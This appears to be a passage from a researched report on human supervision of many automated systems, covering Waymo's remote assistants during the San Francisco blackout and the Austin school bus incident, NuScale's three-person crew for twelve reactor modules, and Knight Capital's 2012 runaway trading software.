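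The system barely helped people who had too little to do. During the quietest periods, their estimated workload rose only from 9.8 to 10.6 on a scale that went up to 62. The software could give them back the tracking task, but it could not create radio calls or faults. A robot supervisor would have the same problem on a day when nothing went wrong. The supervisor could review possible finds, as CoSTAR's did, or briefly drive one robot by hand, since a short period of manual work improved monitoring in the earlier gauge experiments.

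Timing is also difficult. If the software switches tasks between itself and the person too often, the person has to keep checking who is doing what, which adds to the workload. If it waits too long, the busy period may be over before it helps. It also takes over the tasks the person has been neglecting, so they may know little about them when they get them back.

Stress can also inflate workload estimates based on body sensors. On the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the commander's estimated physical workload rose above 60 with very little physical activity, probably because stress had raised their heart and breathing rates. An adaptive system using this estimate might have taken tasks away from someone who was nervous but coping.

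Automation could not have prevented some of the worst overload in the field, which came from failures of the network and the control software. A second supervisor is another option. In OFFSET's last shift, two commanders divided the team's part of the town between them. The one whose workload the researchers measured never reached overload and felt the job had become easier. The other felt busier, partly because they had to keep explaining what they were doing near the boundary.

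## Waymo's remote assistants and their robotaxis

CoSTAR's underground robots notified their supervisor when they could not free themselves. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a similar arrangement between its cars and a pool of people called remote assistants. When a car is unsure what to do, it sends a question, and a free assistant answers it and then takes a question from another car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and no assistant continuously monitored a car or group of cars.

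### How a car asks for help

In remote assistance, a person at a distance advises an automated vehicle that has asked for help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the advice that Aurora's driverless trucks receive with what a dispatcher tells a human truck driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison between its remote assistants and aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish.

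Waymo described how its remote assistance works in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for advice, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. Software routes the request to an available assistant with the right certification. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean or empty, while others are for a path around an obstacle. Advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers.

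The car can also reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter its path.

Waymo's assistants do not steer, brake or accelerate. A specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. This team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never done so outside training. Tesla gives its assistants more control, letting them drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

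Waymo's cars request help when they need it, so the assistants don't have to watch them continuously, a task people did badly in the laboratory. The steady supply of questions also keeps the assistants in practice. If an assistant gets tired and logs out, the software gives the work to someone else.

A remote assistant starts each case with no knowledge of what the car has been doing and needs time to catch up, as people did in Carnegie Mellon's replay experiment. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, which conflict when a scene is confusing.

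The February figures work out at one assistant for about 43 cars. This ratio is not a fan-out in the earlier sense, because no assistant is responsible for particular cars and some cars are parked or charging. Distance driven is a more useful comparison. Waymo's cars covered more than four million miles a week, and keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. That is about 340 miles of driving for each hour of an assistant's work.

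Waymo's assistants could be answering roughly once for every two miles driven. This assumes that an answer takes 15 seconds and that assistants are busy 70 per cent of the time, so that each gives 168 answers an hour. The real rate may be much lower, since answers may take longer and some assistants spend their time on collisions and towing.

The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026. With 70 assistants, that would be about 64 cars each. But Waymo had told Markey that its cars were sending fewer requests for help per mile, and that it would adjust staffing as this continued.

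### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

None of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Motional came closest by describing what the help was for. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The drop suggests that its cars got better at driving around such obstacles, but it doesn't show how often they still need a person's help.

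Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half were in the Philippines, where they needed a local driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Markey's office considered using assistants abroad an unnecessary risk, partly because of the distance.

The report also compared how long information takes to travel between vehicle and assistant. The average one-way delay ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

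A delay of this size matters a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but much less to someone advising a car that drives itself. Understanding the scene takes far longer than a tenth of a second, and waiting for a free assistant may too. The number of requests would be more useful to know than the latency because, combined with handling times and staffing, it would show how close a company is to running out of assistants.

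Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Some state rules apply, and Zoox told the senator that its training follows a California regulation. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate the industry's practices and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

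Several companies told Markey that their vehicles stay safe without an assistant. For example, an Aurora truck that gets no answer should pull off the freeway, and a Waymo car that loses its connection should find a place to pull over. Waymo had faced a different problem two months earlier, when its cars could send questions but had to wait too long for answers.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

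Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. Some cars waited longer than usual for an answer and added to the congestion.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. But by evening, more cars were reaching blacked-out junctions and asking for help, and some stayed put until they got an answer.

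Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each, an average of about two per car, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat.

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

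The city also struggled to reach Waymo. Its emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, said the law allows only 30 seconds. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

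Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It had not done so sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, and because the power company's estimates of when the lights would return were too optimistic. The assistants could not intervene fast enough, and the company was slow to change the whole fleet's goal from carrying passengers to clearing the streets.

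### How the backlog grows

A pool of assistants can quickly fall behind. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 assistants each take 15 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If 300 cars each ask once every four minutes of driving, they send 75 requests a minute. The assistants can just keep up, but they are busy about 94 per cent of the time, well above the 70 per cent limit that Cummings and Mitchell used.

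Then the lights go out. The junctions are crowded and harder to judge, so each answer takes 30 seconds and the assistants can answer only 40 requests a minute. Suppose also that a car stands still until it gets its answer:

| Minute | New requests | Answers | Cars still waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | 66 | 40 | 61 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 81 |
| 5 | 51 | 40 | 107 |
| 10 | 43 | 40 | 132 |
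| Eventually | 40 | 40 | 140 |

The backlog grows by 35 in the first minute, then more slowly, because waiting cars do not send new requests. It levels off when 140 of the 300 cars are standing still and the other 160 send 40 requests a minute. Each request now takes three and a half minutes instead of 15 seconds. A manager who looked only at new requests would see them fall from 75 a minute to 40 and might think the problem was passing.

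To keep up with 75 requests a minute, the company would need 38 assistants, almost twice as many as it has. It could instead park 140 cars at the start. About 160 would still be driving, the same number as with the backlog, but the others would be at the kerb instead of in junctions. The company could also tell all the cars to stop asking about dark signals, which would take effect much faster than calling in more staff.

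The number of questions per mile did not rise in this example, but it did in San Francisco because cars were sending questions about signals that normally need no confirmation. Stopped cars also blocked other cars, and answering a blocked car's question could not free it.

### Why average demand is a poor guide

Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing from detailed records of requests and projections of trips and mileage, broken down by city and time of day. This works well when cars run into trouble for unrelated reasons. If the 300 cars in the example send requests independently, the number of requests varies from minute to minute around an average of 75, with a standard deviation of about nine, and rarely exceeds 100.

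Requests from a larger fleet are even more predictable. With 3,000 cars, the average is 750 requests a minute and the standard deviation is about 27. The standard deviation falls from 12 per cent of the average to 4 per cent, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare assistants. Sharing assistants between cities has the same advantage, because Phoenix may be busy when Austin is quiet.

A blackout removes that advantage, because every car in the dark area has the same problem at the same time. A company that has relied on the predictability of a large fleet to cut spare capacity will have the least in reserve. The blackout may also slow the assistants, fill the emergency hotline and trap the crews who would move the cars. The pilot with 50 drones would face the same difficulty in a sudden storm, although drones, unlike a car at a junction, can land out of the way.

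A rule that works for a small fleet can also become a problem as the fleet grows. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Each check takes one assistant a few seconds when there are few cars, but with hundreds of cars in a blackout, the checks delayed those that most needed help. Many of the requests were probably unnecessary, like false alarms in a control room, because the cars already had a rule for dark signals.

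### Criticisms of Waymo's response

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said they did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

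The queue example supports Koopman's argument for suspending service early, when most cars can still reach the kerb. But some cars had passengers in them, public transport was disrupted, and putting people out on dark streets has its own risks. Waymo could have reduced the number of cars on the road more gradually by accepting no new trips and finishing those under way.

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, focused on what a car does while it waits. Engineers class Waymo's cars as Level 4, meaning that within set conditions they can reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith argued that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably closer to Level 3, which relies on a person to respond when asked. On this view, adding assistants would only hide the problem. A car that could move out of the way by itself would cause far less trouble,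 however long it waited.

Smith also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Handling requests badly could cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants would alone. For example, if one Waymo is blocking four others, an assistant should help the blocking car first, but software that treats every car separately may put it at the back of the queue.

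Smith offered this as speculation, along with two other possibilities. The blackout might have cut off mobile communications, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo described a backlog but did not say whether poor sorting made it worse. The company later told the city that it had created a triage system for operational problems, which suggests that Smith had identified a real weakness.

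### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistants. Jain told the hearing that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars crossing dark junctions "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". One message replaces hundreds of separate answers, much like the group orders in OFFSET.

The change also removes a human check at junctions where the car was unsure. It may still be an improvement overall if the cars already handle dark signals well, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do. However, Waymo did not report how many of those crossings an assistant had confirmed, so the total does not show how well the cars manage without help. The change also depends on Waymo learning of the outage quickly and correctly.

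Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and promised better emergency planning with the city. At the hearing, it declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars, how long stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more people, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. It can take these steps without predicting what will cause a backlog. Having fewer cars in service could stop a backlog from growing, provided the company acts before too many are stuck.

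Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026. Heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of them, and some ran out of battery, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Sending the cars data about power cuts would not have helped, because the traffic came from a crowd leaving the show.

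Lurie then asked California for statewide standards on how robotaxis operate during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. Unlike rules about licences and latency, standards like these could require companies to prepare for a surge in requests.

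### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a remote assistant answered in time but gave the wrong answer, whereas in the blackout answers had come too late. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the Austin incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles.

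At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

A Waymo robotaxi sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed the bus, the assistant answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

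The car correctly detected the bus, stopped, identified its own uncertainty and sent the assistant the right question. It drove on just after the assistant wrongly answered "No", but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account does not explain why the assistant gave that answer or why the car relied on it.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain this case. A delay of 150 milliseconds is unlikely to explain it either, because the bus had been stopped long enough for several vehicles to pass it. A poor camera view, a misread question and pressure to answer quickly are all possible causes, but no public evidence supports any of them.

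The wording of the question may also have made a mistake more likely. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" to either one would have produced the same answer. Asking whether the stop arms were out would have directed the assistant to the detail that mattered.

Markey's office argued that the event casts doubt on the companies' claims that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The companies' examples mostly concern advice that conflicts with something the vehicle can detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. The ability to refuse advice offers the least protection when a car requests help because it cannot settle a question itself. The car in Austin was in that position, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

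A safer design would consider how much harm each mistake could do. If an assistant wrongly says that a school bus has its signals on, the car loses perhaps a minute, but if the assistant wrongly says that they are off, the car may drive past children crossing the road. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a stopped school bus, or keep the car waiting until its own sensors show that the stop arms have folded. Either would take more time, but school buses are rare enough that this should add little to the assistants' total work.

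Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the robotaxi and the remote assistant need to be acceptably safe in combination. A company that tests the car and certifies the assistant separately could miss a failure like the one in Austin, where the car stopped correctly and then acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

### Other school bus incidents

By the time of the January event, the Austin school district had counted about two dozen such incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers also break this law. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymos.

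Waymo had already tried to fix the problem in December 2025, when it recalled 3,067 cars for a software update because they could pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

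On 12 January the car stopped and then passed the bus, as in the pattern described in the recall, but in this case an assistant had told it that the signals were off. This does not show that assistants caused the other incidents. The remedy depends on the cause, because training assistants better cannot prevent errors that a car makes without contacting them, and an assistant's mistake may still happen with better software.

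The NTSB is examining the Austin incidents together. It added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

### Faults the car does not recognise

Because remote assistants help only when the car requests it, the car has to detect its own faults. If it misclassifies a closed lane as open, the error won't trigger a request, and no assistant is watching to catch it.

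California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Rivers reports that Waymo's recall later that month covered cars that had entered closed freeway lanes and cars that had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. The cars may not have detected these faults, or they may have requested help and received bad advice, as in Austin.

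Some events also happen too fast for the car to ask a remote assistant for help. In January 2026, a Waymo braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo told Markey that the car is responsible for avoiding collisions and that requests for assistance are not meant for that purpose. Bainbridge also recommended that automation handle failures this fast.

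Making the cars ask for help more often would catch some of the faults they now miss, but it would also increase the risk of another backlog. It would not catch mistakes the car is confident about. To find those, someone has to compare what the car did with what it should have done. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car and audits them regularly, but if a car never asked for help, there is no interaction to audit.

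In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded vehicles passing the buses' stop arms, and the school district reported the incidents to the authorities. Such checks find mistakes only after they happen, but they do not depend on the car detecting its own mistakes. They are also useful for the whole fleet, because cars with the same software are likely to fail in the same situations.

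## One control room for twelve nuclear reactors

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars needed answers within minutes, and many had to wait in the road. Delays matter much less for machines that can wait safely for days. The American company NuScale has designed a nuclear plant in which one crew would run up to 12 small reactors, or modules, from a single control room. The reactors should cool themselves after an accident without anyone's help.

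American rules require a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would mean up to 12 people for a full NuScale plant. NuScale proposed six instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that number in its 2020 review of the design, *Human Factors Engineering*. NuScale had tested a crew of three in 2019, and the NRC approved it in May 2021. The minimum crew is two senior operators, whose licences allow them to direct others, and one ordinary operator.

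NuScale (2021) assumed in its control room staffing plan that staff other than these three would direct refuelling and help manage the workload in busy periods. An unlicensed operator would contact outside agencies in an emergency, and the crew would not have to fight fires.

### Giving the crew time

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of today's plants need pumps to remove it. NuScale's modules instead rely on passive safety systems, which use natural processes such as the circulation of water as it heats and cools. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the NRC, noted in *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that operators don't have to step in for 72 hours in any accident the plant must be designed to withstand.

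Operators have only two important actions left: adding water to the reactor vessel and adding water to the containment vessel around it. Both are for much rarer accidents in which several safety systems fail, and one person can do either from the control room. NuScale's staffing plan gives operators about 90 minutes in one such accident, while the NRC review puts the tightest limit at about 30 minutes. NuScale revised its risk analysis after its first tests in 2016, leaving less time than those tests had allowed. The NRC compared the crews' recorded times with the new limit and found that they still met it.

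These margins matter most when several modules need help at once. Suppose a fault affects all 12 modules and each needs five minutes of one operator's attention. A single operator would need an hour to deal with them all. The order would hardly matter if 72 hours were available, but in 30 minutes the operator could deal with only six modules. Three operators working separately could finish all 12 in 20 minutes, but nobody would be free to oversee the plant.

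The plan is therefore much safer if a failure in one module's safety systems doesn't spread to the others. The Advisory Committee said it would look at how independent each module's protection system is when a company applies for a licence.

The design also makes it simple to change goals in an emergency. A Tomahawk operator has to decide which target to abandon, but a reactor crew can shut down a module and let it cool. The plant loses some electricity, and the crew can then turn to the next module.

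### Finding a fault among 12 modules

NuScale's plant is more automated than other American nuclear plants, and its screens do much of the sorting that a crew would otherwise do. In a presentation, NuScale (2020) described three levels of message: alarms, cautions and routine notifications. Each module has a display of its critical safety functions, the basic conditions that keep the fuel safe. Software checks these functions continuously. Another display shows trends for all 12 modules.

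Alarms link to the procedures for dealing with them. In an emergency, operators can follow procedures based on the plant's readings without first working out what caused the problem. This makes diagnosis less urgent, which helps a small crew because diagnosing one module takes attention from the other 11.

The NRC observed that the displays worked in the 2016 tests. When one module's power rose unexpectedly, the operators identified the change within seconds of it appearing on the screen.

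The Advisory Committee nevertheless warned that operators might trust the computer-driven displays too much. It recommended drills in which the displays fail completely and others in which they fail partly and confusingly. Partial failures may be harder to handle because a screen with a few wrong readings, unlike a blank one, may still look normal.

### The simulator tests

In August 2016, two six-person crews each worked through three difficult scenarios in a full simulator of the control room. NuScale later ran a broader seven-week test under normal and emergency conditions. In May 2019, it tested two three-person crews drawn from participants in the broader test. Each crew faced three new scenarios, for a total of six trials.

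To build the new scenarios, NuScale combined its most demanding kinds of event with tasks chosen at random from a list of high-workload tasks. The NRC, which watched recordings of the trials, described the scenarios in general terms:

- **Core damage:** the crew faced damage to a reactor's fuel that NuScale had made impossible to prevent.
- **Trouble in two modules:** one module had a serious accident of a kind that can occur at low power or during shutdown, while other events occurred in a second module.
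- **A fault in every module:** the crew had to shut down all the affected modules by hand, though without time pressure.

According to NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020), crews had to complete the required tasks within set times to pass, including declaring an emergency within 15 minutes. NuScale also measured workload and situation awareness, but poor scores led to further investigation rather than automatic failure.

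Operators rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers mental demand, time pressure and frustration, among other things. They also answered questions about the state of the plant during and after each scenario. Both crews met all the pass criteria. On average, operators answered 97 per cent of the awareness questions correctly, and their workload was low:

| Role | Average workload | Lowest average | Highest average |
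|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 18 | 11 | 25 |
| First reactor operator | 21 | 15 | 28 |
| Second reactor operator | 13 | 10 | 15 |

The highest single rating was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in the scenario the crew could not win. Both supervisors said the scenario was very stressful.

No crew could have reached the workload level that the NRC classed as unacceptable. In reviewing the six-person crew, the NRC treated Task Load Index scores from 75 to 100 as undesirable and scores above 100 as unacceptable, but the index has a maximum of 100. The limits came from a guideline on the percentage of available time that tasks take up, which can exceed 100. The three-person crews' averages were low enough that a stricter limit would probably not have changed the result.

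The most direct evidence on crew size comes from a rehearsal before the 2019 tests, in which the three-person crews worked through the scenarios that six-person crews had faced in 2016. The smaller crews completed every timed task within its limit, reported similar workload and had the same average awareness score, 93 per cent. Halving the crew therefore seemed to do little harm, but the smaller crews had about 380 hours of training for the broader test and 34 more before the 2019 tests. The NRC described the 2016 crews' training as minimal by the standards of working plants. NuScale also could not guarantee that nobody had seen the old scenarios, though the NRC thought it unlikely that anyone had.

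### Acting on the wrong module

*Human-Performance Issues Related to the Design and Operation of Small Modular Reactors*, a study for the NRC, identified 30 potential human-performance problems, according to a later guide for the agency's reviewers. Some arise from running many similar units in one place.

An operator might respond to an alarm from module 7 by mistakenly changing a setting on module 8. NuScale links alarms, procedures and controls so that operators search less and have fewer chances to pick the wrong module. In the 2019 tests, NuScale recorded minor mistakes, mostly in communication and administration, but nobody operated the wrong component.

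Six trials are too few to show that wrong-module errors are rare. A crew that made one in every five scenarios on average would still have about a 26 per cent chance of making none in six trials. Such an error could do more harm than an ordinary slip, because it may disturb a healthy reactor while leaving the faulty one unattended. But the long time margins give the crew a better chance to notice and correct it.

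One module may also be starting up while another runs at full power and a third cools down for refuelling, so a reading that is normal for one may be a sign of trouble in another. NuScale's displays are meant to help the crew keep track of each module's state. The plant also disconnects a module before a separate team refuels it, but the crew still has to prepare the module for refuelling and start it up afterwards while the others keep running.

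### When one module takes all the attention

A serious fault in one module can draw the crew's attention away from the rest. NuScale's main defences against this are software that keeps checking every module's safety functions and a supervisor who is responsible for the whole plant. Clear roles also seem to matter. *Staffing in small modular reactors* describes licensed operators in a six-unit simulator who were given no defined plan for working together. They varied in how they organised themselves and assigned responsibility.

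In the third 2019 scenario, both crews stopped an administrative task when a module developed a problem, and one crew never finished it. The NRC considered this reasonable because the task had no deadline and the fault was more important. But a crew could put off a check on a healthy module in the same way, and nobody would know until later whether the delay mattered.

In 2010, Eitrheim and colleagues tested three-person crews on simulated, highly automated nuclear processes. The crews performed their tasks better with one process than with two, but had better situation awareness with two. They may have sacrificed some task performance to keep an overview. NuScale tested its crews only with 12 modules, so its results show that the crews met the required standard, but not how much better they would have done with fewer modules.

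### What the simulator could not test

All three operators were in the control room throughout the 2019 trials, but the approved plan lets one of them be elsewhere on the site. The crew can also fall below three for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent. When the NRC asked about letting an operator leave the control room, NuScale replied that accidents at the plant develop slowly, which leaves ample time for that person to return. The NRC agreed that the two remaining operators could manage the few important actions. This is plausible, but it relies on the design's time margins, since the crews never had to start a scenario one person short.

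A typical shift would be much quieter than the tests. Operators reported very low workload in the seven-week test, and the NRC considered whether they might have too little to do. It concluded that the low workload did no harm, because they still completed nearly all their tasks and answered 94 per cent of the awareness questions correctly. But people in a test expect something to happen. An operator at a reliable plant might go for months without a serious fault, and Bainbridge expected skills and attention to fade in those conditions.

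The simulator may also be wrong in ways that nobody can yet detect. Engineers normally check a training simulator against the plant it represents, but NuScale acknowledged that it could not do this because no such plant existed. It checked the simulator against the design instead, which cannot reveal a mistake in the design's assumptions about how the modules behave.

### Waiting for a real plant

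No NuScale plant is operating yet. In 2023, the company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled what would have been the first, in Idaho. Operators already run four reactors from one control room at a Canadian plant that NuScale visited, but running 12 with a minimum of three licensed operators is new.

In 2025 the NRC approved a newer NuScale design, the US460, which has six modules instead of 12. Each module is more powerful, but the plant produces less electricity overall. NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the three-person plan among the documents approved for this design. The NRC accepted NuScale's process for designing the control room, but noted that the human-factors work was "not yet complete". The three-person plan applies only if the final design still requires no operator action in the accidents it must withstand, and keeps the two important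 actions simple enough for one person. A plant's owner would also have to ask the NRC for an exemption from its staffing rules.

The NRC has also written guidance for Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules under which companies propose their own crew sizes. The NRC would judge whether each proposal suits the plant's design and workload, without prescribing a number of operators for each reactor. This would make simulator tests like NuScale's more important. *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026), from Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, calls for more research on people's role in running several reactors from one control room.

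The Advisory Committee supported the three-person crew but recommended adding independent engineering expertise while the first plant starts up and rises to full power, until its operators have experience running several modules together. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who could give the crew an independent view of an emergency. NuScale's plan drops this position and relies on the second senior operator, who may also be busy at the controls.

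## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, began sending huge numbers of unintended orders to the stock market, costing the firm about $10 million a minute on average. Its staff lacked the margin available to NuScale's operators, who would have about 30 minutes to act even in the tightest case and can shut down a reactor while they work out what is wrong. Knight's staff soon saw that something was wrong, but they didn't realise that only one of eight seemingly identical servers was faulty. When they tried to fix the problem, they spread the fault to the other seven.

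The main account of the failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### How one server came to be different

Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in shares listed in the United States. Its automated router, SMARS, split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Eight servers ran SMARS, so Knight's staff were in effect supervising eight copies of the same automated agent.

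The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A "yes" now marked the order as part of the new programme on servers with the new code, but it still started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

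Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. The omission caused no harm until the exchange's programme began and orders arrived with the flag set.

The SEC's findings and a New York Times report by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*, give this timeline for the morning:

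| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | A Knight system starts emailing staff about an error in SMARS |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens and the eighth server begins sending child orders without stopping |
| Within minutes | The New York Stock Exchange contacts Knight about the unusual trading |
| 9:58 a.m. | The exchange's trading volume peaks, at about six times its recent average |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight's faulty orders have stopped and volume is nearly back to normal |

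In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per parent order, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74 and would have to buy them back.

Knight later put its loss at $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Most of the trades stood. According to Bloomberg News, the exchange reviewed 140 securities and cancelled trades in only six. Knight survived because investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

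### Emails that nobody treated as a warning

Knight could have prevented the faulty trading before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 until then, the missed server caused Knight's system to send a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened, either.

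Knight had never told its staff that the emails were alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless calls them "alerts" and recommends discipline in handling alerts as a remedy, which makes the failure sound like the disregard of alarms seen in laboratory studies. Someone reading the emails might have found the wording reassuring, since Knight had meant Power Peg to be disabled. Only someone who knew that the new code should have removed Power Peg altogether would have wondered why a server was still sending messages about it.

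Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times as much. Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also gave no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

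### The correction that spread the fault

While the orders continued, staff replaced the new code with the old code on the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders still arrived with the flag set, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly over the servers, a flagged order's chance of reaching a faulty one rose from one in eight to 100%.

The SEC did not give the time of this step, so its share of the loss is unknown. The step may have caused the peak in trading at 9:58, or the peak may only reflect more flagged orders reaching the eighth server.

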